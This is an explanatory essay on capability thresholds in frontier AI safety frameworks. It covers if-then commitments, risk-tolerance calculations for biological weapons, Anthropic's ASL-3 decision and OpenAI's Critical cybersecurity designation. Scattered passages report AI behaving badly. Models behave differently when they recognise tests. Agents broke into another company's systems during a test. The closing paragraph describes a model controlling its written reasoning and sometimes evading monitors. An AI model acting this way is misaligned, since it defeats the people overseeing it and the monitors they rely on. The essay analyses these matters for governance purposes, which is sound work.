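# Capability thresholds in an organisation's own AI governance: models, systems and the development process

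## How an if-then commitment works and what it can apply to

An if-then commitment is a promise to take stated measures if an AI capability reaches a stated level. The measures might be tighter security, narrower access or a halt to further training. The stated level is the capability threshold, sometimes called a tripwire. Companies that build the most capable AI gather these promises in a frontier safety framework, a public policy that sets out their thresholds, tests and safeguards.

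If-then commitments appeal partly because people can agree to them while disagreeing about when, or whether, dangerous capabilities will arrive. Someone who expects such capabilities next year expects the safeguards then too, while someone who doubts they will ever arrive expects to pay for little more than some testing. Karnofsky (2024) made this argument in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He had helped to develop the idea of these commitments the year before. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, and has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

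### One commitment, piece by piece

Karnofsky's worked example starts from the fear that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that far more people could make one. Turning a harm like that into a capability level takes threat modelling, which means working out who would do what with the model's help. Karnofsky sets the level at a model whose coaching would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. As rough figures, he suggests the chance might be anything above 10 percent and the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.

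Nobody can run the test that would settle whether a model has reached this level, because it would have volunteers make and release a real weapon. Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless organism, which is informative but slow and expensive. A human expert could stand in for a future model, advising one group over a chat channel while a control group works alone. Evaluators could then turn the transcripts into automated questions, for example by showing a model a photograph of a participant's half-finished work and asking what has gone wrong. The cheapest and, when Karnofsky wrote, most common approach is to set the model a task strictly easier than the feared one, such as answering biology questions.

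A model that fails the easy task presumably cannot do the hard one, but a pass does not show whether it can. Karnofsky's second paper that year, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposed "limit evals" for this situation. These are the hardest relevant tests that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could then confirm that, so Karnofsky argued that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model had it and act.

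Test scores can mislead in other ways too. A low score may only mean that the testers did too little elicitation, which is the use of better prompts, further training or extra tools to bring out abilities that a quick test misses. A high score may reflect memorised answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, which means starting the safeguards when tests suggest that the threshold is near. Several companies did something similar in 2025, when they applied stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

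The example requires two safeguards. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Neither safeguard is enough alone, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A "red team" tests the first safeguard by trying to break it. For the second, Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew on guidelines from the research organisation RAND, which match levels of security to types of attacker.

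If the safeguards are not ready, Karnofsky's developer does not deploy the model or even store it, and in practice pauses further development once warning signs appear. Real policies give developers more options. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework allowed the company to pause deployment or development, or to add other protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests. Some proposals also contain an escape clause for cases where a less careful rival is racing ahead. An early version appears in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals. It suggested that a developer might continue if it judged the risks from others' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted every alternative. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling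 was no longer safe.

Companies tend to be vague about who decides. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They could not tell who held the final decision or a veto, and most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as a pause. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. The overall median was 18 percent, and the best score, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. These overall scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, and they measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the demanding criteria only partly explain the low scores.

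### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first of these policies on 19 September 2023. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted AI into "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic put its own models of the time at level 2. Level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that had low-level autonomous capabilities. Level 4 was not yet defined, and Anthropic promised to write that level's safety measures before reaching level 3. The scheme implied that Anthropic would temporarily pause training more powerful models if safety work fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement to the British government, called this pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

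Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach, and a week later ARC Evals published its own explanation. It wrote that a good policy covers limits (which observations would make it unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. By the end of 2024, Karnofsky had observed that the companies published thresholds with little explanation of how they had arrived at them. He did not blame them, since thorough research might have taken years while capabilities advanced. He sketched six candidate thresholds of his own and gave reasons for them. Five concerned weapons, persuasion and cyberattacks, and the sixth was the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

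By then, governments had taken up the idea. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model or system. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Four more companies signed the commitments later. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

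Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy by then, over half of them during 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies and finds nine recurring elements.

| Element | Policies with it | Absent from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
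| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Provision for updates | 12 | none |

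Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements in METR's list. The elements that every company includes are the ones that constrain them least. The fewest companies include eliciting a model's full capabilities, without which a model can cross a threshold unnoticed, and conditions for halting development, the most demanding commitment. The three companies without capability thresholds grade their models or uses by assessed risk instead. METR's list shows only whether a policy contains an element, however loosely worded.

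California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, has published a separate compliance framework to meet it. The frameworks keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* judged that the newest and fuller frameworks of five leading companies still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

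### A model, a system, a development process

The policies are inconsistent about what a threshold applies to. The Seoul signatories wrote of "a model or system". OpenAI writes of "covered systems" and Google DeepMind of "models or systems", while California's law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refer to the capabilities of a model. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5 and ChatGPT. GPT-5 is a model, a trained network that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. An organisation's whole effort to develop AI is distinct from both and can have its own thresholds.

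Suppose a company has trained a model that writes good code. A threshold for the model might be that it solves 80 percent of a fixed set of programming problems, each of which would take an engineer about an hour. Testers give the model the problems and count how many it solves. The result applies to one set of weights, and the obvious safeguard is to protect those weights. The company tests again when it trains the next model.

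Now its engineers give the same model a terminal, the company's code base and a memory, and write a program that assigns tasks to 500 copies and has them check each other's work. The weights have not changed, but this system can finish projects that the model could not finish in a single answer. A system-level threshold would describe what the whole system can do, such as complete a two-week engineering project unaided. Testers have to specify the tools, instructions, number of copies and computing budget, because the result depends on all of them. The company could also cross such a threshold without any training, by raising the budget or improving the tools. In a 2023 footnote, METR counted better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as part of the "scaling" that a policy should govern. The company still needs to protect the weights, but it also needs to limit what the copies can access and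 have someone monitor what they do.

Suppose next that the company's researchers hand their coding to this system. If coding took 40 percent of the time in a typical project and the system does it ten times as fast, the project now takes 60 percent plus 4 percent of its former time, so research goes only about 1.6 times as fast. If the system later learns to choose experiments as well, the pace could jump without any change in the coding score. A development-process threshold therefore describes the company, as in "a year's progress now takes six months", and the evidence for it is in the company's project records. Another company with the same model might see no acceleration because it uses the model badly or lacks the computing power to run more experiments.

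Faster AI development affects every other threshold because it leaves less time to prepare safeguards. If the pace doubles, a buffer that gave the company six months gives it three. METR wrote in 2023 that AI able to automate AI research might require protective measures far beyond any available, and that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause in that case. By METR's count, automated AI research is now among the three dangers that company policies most often cover. Companies word the threshold differently, and they often define it by what a model can do, although their concern is a change in their own pace of development.

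### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, but a capability threshold specifies neither. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025), frontier safety policies use capability levels as a proxy for risk, presuming that certain levels are intolerable without protective measures. This is practical because a developer can test what a model does before releasing it, but has no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their probability.

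In the complete chain that Stelling and colleagues describe, a company first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once that sign reaches a threshold. Finally, it uses a risk model to show why meeting the standard keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance. Most frameworks have something like the second step but little of the first or third. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining their tolerance. An outsider can therefore often read what a company plans to do at a given threshold, but not how much risk it considers acceptable once those measures are in place.

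The proxy also misses changes in risk that occur while the model stays the same. Karnofsky concedes that, in the weapons example, tight enough controls on DNA synthesis could make a weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice, and writes that "No AI risk is only about AI". Access matters as much, because a capability that is tolerable behind a monitored service may not be tolerable once the developer publishes the weights and users can strip out the safeguards. If the worry is that an AI will act harmfully of its own accord, what it tends to do matters as well as what it can do. The European code accordingly requires companies to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities but lets them add propensities and risk estimates. A company can also use triggers other than capabilities for extra scrutiny, such as a new tool or a wider group of users.

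If-then commitments suit some harms poorly, however well a company chooses its capability thresholds. Karnofsky limits them mainly to dangers that can feasibly be prevented, and thinks harms that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by noticing them and reacting. Pistillo would still use capabilities, but break them into smaller, standardised precursors that appear earlier. He would also bring the deployment context back into the assessment by having companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

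## From a feared harm to a capability level: biological and chemical weapons

Biological and chemical weapons have the most developed capability thresholds of any danger that company policies cover. There are two ways to derive such a threshold. One is to start from a harm, identify what prevents it today, and look for the AI capability that would remove that obstacle. The other is to start from the amount of risk a company or society will tolerate and work back to the capability that would raise the risk above that amount.

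### The missing expertise

In an appendix to his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky argues that someone with the right expertise could make certain chemical and biological weapons on a fairly modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to obtain. The main obstacle is that few people have the expertise, and very few of those would want to use it this way. Expert-level coaching from a model would remove that obstacle, so he sets his threshold at the ability to provide it. Ideally, he would test whether people with the model succeed more often than people without it.

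The argument depends on an expert being able to coach a novice from a distance. Karnofsky says only that this might be possible and that experiments to test it were under way. If laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skills people learn by practice, then even a perfect adviser would help less than he supposes. A threshold defined by the quality of the advice would then trigger too early.

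Karnofsky sets other conditions for a good threshold besides a plausible route to harm. The safeguards must be difficult to put in place, since a company can adopt easy ones without a prior commitment as soon as a danger seems plausible. The capability should also be one that might emerge fairly soon. The potential damage must be very large. He looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. In principle, the expected damage that the safeguards prevent should outweigh their expense and the benefits that people lose when a company delays or restricts a useful model.

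He counts only the damage that remains after society has had a chance to respond. AI-assisted fraud may not meet this condition, because banks could improve their detection after the first incidents. A weapon that caused a pandemic would give society no such chance, and estimates of the economic cost of COVID-19 run to trillions of dollars.

Karnofsky proposes a separate, higher threshold for state weapons programmes, which a model would reach if it enabled several moderately resourced programmes to match what a well-resourced team of top experts could do in 2023. Evaluators would need different participants for this test, with about as much expertise as the staff of a second-tier programme, and would see whether the model let them do work that normally takes the best specialists. As a precedent, Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged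 recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

The safeguards also differ, because at the higher threshold they have to withstand state-backed attackers. With only one threshold, a company would have to either require that level of security for every model that can coach a novice or leave the more capable models underprotected. Anthropic adopted a related division in its 2026 policy rewrite, separating help with non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2).

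### Working back from a tolerated risk

Karnofsky's method leads to a capability level but gives no estimate of how much risk remains just below it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that a company or regulator first decide how much risk to accept. It then builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from a model's capabilities to the harm. This map may at first cover only a few key scenarios, because nobody can list them all. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk along those pathways exceeds the limit. If a company expresses every danger in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can also check whether its limits are consistent or whether it accepts far more risk from cyberattacks than from weapons.

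Suppose a regulator will tolerate an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year that someone carries out a catastrophic attack with a model's help, and that 100 people a year would try. For probabilities this small, the added yearly risk is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success that the model adds to each. The model may therefore add at most 1 in a million (1 in 10,000 divided by 100) to each person's chance of success. The table shows how this limit changes with the assumptions. All the figures are invented.

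| Tolerated added risk per year | Attempts per year | Attempts that safeguards defeat | Most the model may add to each attempt's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | none | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | none | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | none | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 percent | 1 in 10,000 |

A capability threshold makes sense only together with its safeguards, as the last row shows. If safeguards defeat 99 of every 100 attempts, the company can release a model a hundred times more helpful to attackers at the same risk. The second row shows how much the result depends on the number of people who would attempt an attack. An AI company is poorly placed to know that number because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies know what their models can do but governments hold the intelligence about malicious actors.

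A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would be lax by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable yearly probabilities for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion. British regulators treated 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. Some regulators tighten their limits faster than the death toll grows. Under a Dutch nuclear rule, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. The comparison is imperfect, because these limits often apply to a single installation and a regulator may accept more risk from a technology with larger benefits. But even adopting the laxest figure in the survey, 1 in a million, would lead to the third row of the table.

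A threshold that sounds cautious for one person can permit a great deal of risk across everyone who might use the model. Karnofsky suggested, as an illustration, that a "substantial chance" of success might mean more than 10 percent. A model that gave each person a 1 percent chance would fall well short of that level, but if 100 people a year tried, the world could still expect one successful attack a year, which is 10,000 times the tolerance in the example. His buffer would start the safeguards somewhat earlier, and perhaps far fewer than 100 people would try.

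A risk limit also requires definitions that a capability threshold can leave out. Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds, and would count it in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths. But it is unclear which baseline to use for measuring the added risk. If the baseline includes rival companies' models, each company can excuse its own release by pointing to the others. The limit also needs a time period. Twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but a weapon might take several years to develop, so the harm could fall outside that period.

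Koessler and colleagues do not want companies to follow such a calculation mechanically. Estimates of such rare and extreme events are unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to underestimate the risk. A partial remedy is to have a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final number. Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk limits to help set their capability thresholds, and for now should base their decisions mainly on those thresholds. They would also prefer regulators to set the risk limits, because the public bears the risk.

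Even a company that accepted the calculation could not check the result by experiment. If nobody in a group of volunteers succeeds, the true success rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about three divided by the size of the group. To show that the rate is below the example's ceiling of 1 in a million, evaluators would need about three million volunteers, none of whom succeeded. With 77 volunteers and no successes, the true rate could still be almost 4 percent, nearly 40,000 times that ceiling. Companies therefore use easier proxy tests and judge how far the results are from the danger.

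### Acting without an answer

In May 2025, Anthropic faced that judgement with a new model, Claude Opus 4. Under its policy, a model would reach the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in acquiring, making or using them. The phrase doesn't specify how much help is significant. Karnofsky had made the same complaint about company thresholds in 2024, when OpenAI wrote of "meaningfully improved assistance" and Google of "significantly enabling a non-expert". The vagueness did little harm while models failed easy tests, because they were below the threshold on any reading. Once models do well on those tests, the company has to decide how much help counts as significant.

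Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company decided to activate these stronger protections. It had judged that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need them, although the model had improved on some weapons-related proxy tasks. After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start finding their faults. Claude Opus 4 then clearly outperformed its predecessor on some proxies, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

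Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the two models covers tests including knowledge questions, long virology tasks, expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helped people. These did not settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic remarked that the closer a model comes, the longer it takes to find out. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, because its policy requires them both for a model that reaches the threshold and for one that the company has not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon.

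Anthropic designed the safeguards for this danger. Its outside experts believed that a model would contribute mostly through repeated exchanges over a long period, so the company made little effort to block single facts that anyone can look up. It concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's protections across many questions. Separate AI models, called classifiers, monitor what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of harmful material. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, which makes such a large file hard to steal unnoticed.

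OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company defined "High" capability in biology and chemistry as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but treated it as High anyway. It has since taken the same precautionary approach to cybersecurity.

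### A trial with 153 novices

While the two companies were making these decisions, researchers were preparing a test much closer to Karnofsky's ideal experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Claude Opus 4 series. The models ran without safety classifiers.

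The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and were given no protocols or guidance on which supplies to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

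Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without AI. Even that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, though it met the standard among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

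Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with a moderate hindrance, no effect or more than a doubling of the chance of success, but a modest benefit is the most plausible. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, having seen how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

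The trial was too small for its main result to show that the weapons thresholds are alarmist. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual completion rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better. Newer models may also help more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

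The trial is equally weak evidence that these models had already made novices dangerous. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified the DNA work. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies for that work, and the novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that tacit knowledge is a real obstacle and that watching someone do the work conveys it better than written advice. Models had by then outperformed experts on several written biology tests, so a company that relied on those scores alone would probably have overestimated how much the models help a novice in the laboratory.

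Another reason the trial cannot settle the matter is that the same measured effect can be tolerable or intolerable, depending on a novice's chance of success without AI, which no one knows. Suppose that the estimate of 1.42 applied to a whole attack, which nobody has shown. If the novice's chance without AI were 1 in a million, the model would add 0.42 in a million and stay below the ceiling in the invented example. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the model would add 42 in a million, far above the ceiling. At the upper end of the interval, 2.62, the model would exceed the ceiling even with the lower starting chance.

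The trial's timing also limits its use. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Claude Opus 4. The trial also needed outside funding, partly from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies founded. The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and the researchers consulted it on parts of the design but gave it no authority over them. A company that releases models every few months cannot wait for such a trial each time, but it could use one to check whether its quicker proxies predict what people achieve in a laboratory.

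### The price of a false alarm

If good evidence arrives after the decision, a company has to choose whether it would rather risk acting needlessly or failing to act on a real danger. Taken literally, a rule to act whenever danger cannot be ruled out would apply to every model. MIRI's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but not that it has no more, because better prompting or tools may always reveal more. Karnofsky likewise doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" avoids this problem but leaves the company to judge how far is sufficient.

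Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for harms that are graver and less reversible. How wide it should be also depends on what the safeguards cost, as the invented example shows. Karnofsky quotes an estimate of $13.8 trillion for the output lost to COVID-19 by 2024. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of a loss that size is an expected loss of about $1.4 billion a year, without counting deaths. Safeguards that removed this risk for $14 million a year would be worth having even if there were only a 1 percent chance that the model was dangerous enough to pose it. A pause that cost $1 billion would be worth it only if that chance were more than 70 percent. On these figures, a company can reasonably add classifiers on weak evidence but demand much stronger evidence before it stops development.

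Anthropic's safeguards were relatively cheap, with the classifiers adding only moderate computing costs by the company's account. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. The people most likely to ask such questions are researchers who study dangerous pathogens to prevent disease. Anthropic therefore lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some of the blocking, which helps established laboratories more than students or small institutions with no relationship to the company.

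Precaution can also weaken a company's incentive to find out whether a model needs safeguards. Once they are running, the company gains little from an expensive study that might show they were never needed. If it then applies safeguards to every new model by default, the threshold no longer distinguishes between models, and outsiders cannot tell whether the danger has grown.

Once a developer publishes its model's weights, users can remove any classifiers it has added, and it cannot withdraw the model if later tests go badly. It can therefore act on an unresolved doubt only by withholding the weights. Karnofsky allows that some risks might justify restrictions on a company's closed models but not the loss of an open one.

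## Thresholds for a whole system: OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity level

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the organisation ARC Prize published two sets of results for the model on the same benchmark. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in one test set-up and 99.9 percent in the other. If a company had set a threshold at 80 percent without specifying the set-up, whether Astra reached it would have depended on which set-up the company used.

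The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two set-ups differ in what the model retains as it plays. In the "Standard harness", the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the "Provider Adapter", its hidden reasoning also carries over from one request to the next, and OpenAI's software condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort.

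| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The maximum-effort run cost about $17,000 in the adapter, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

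The standard harness suits comparisons between companies' models because it tests them all under the same conditions. Much of the press, including The Next Web, exaggerated the progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, Astra, by comparing Astra's 99.9 percent in the adapter with Sol's 7.8 percent in the standard harness. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retained reasoning and condensed conversations greatly improved Sol's results. For a capability threshold, a model's higher score matters more, because users and attackers will choose the set-up that works best. ARC-AGI-3 scores are weak evidence of danger because the benchmark measures puzzle-solving, but results on a test of a dangerous capability could depend just as much on the set-up.

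### What Critical requires

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold partly allows for this. The company's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two levels for each danger it tracks. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

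A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. In the first, a "tool-augmented model" finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks that exploit them, without human help. In the second, a model plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Both conditions describe a system, since a model without tools can plan an attack but cannot carry it out. When OpenAI restated the threshold in August and September 2026, it dropped "tool-augmented" but still said that a Critical model could do these things "with the right tools and access". OpenAI may have dropped the term only to shorten the text. Neither version specifies which tools, or how much access, a tester should provide.

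OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well, because a Critical model could do severe harm from inside the company. It also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified these measures, but another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

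*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that month, praises the new version for covering misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". It raises particular concern about the cybersecurity thresholds.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI began pausing work before it reached any conclusion about Astra. In July 2026, hundreds of its agents acting together during a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a later investigation by METR. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest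 models intended for release.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger protection of the weights.

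Eleven days later, a significant number of projects and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors now had to cover every use of Astra with tools. If they signalled that a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so it is unclear from this episode whether the capability threshold alone would have been enough.

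OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two unknown flaws. Experts then had it examine a well-protected browser and operating system, and it turned new flaws in both into working attacks. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI was extrapolating from a few examples. Its framework permits this, and the judgement was on the cautious side.

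In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before the designation. The framework's halt therefore never stopped development after OpenAI officially declared a model Critical. One interpretation is that the policy worked early, because OpenAI restricted its work as soon as it had serious doubts and used the time to prepare. Another is that OpenAI could choose when to make the designation, and made it once the most disruptive consequence no longer applied. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is right, because the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard to compare the new safeguards with. OpenAI itself decided what level Astra had reached, what protection that level required and whether the safeguards provided it.

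The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access for paying users and outside developers over the following days. It gave the strongest cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to approved defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, OpenAI combined the model's refusals with classifiers and monitoring. The company warned that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

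OpenAI needed several layers of safeguards because none was reliable alone. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers still had to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. One of those layers, monitoring, had become weaker. Monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than its predecessor did. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A new model can therefore make a system less safe even if the company keeps every existing safeguard.

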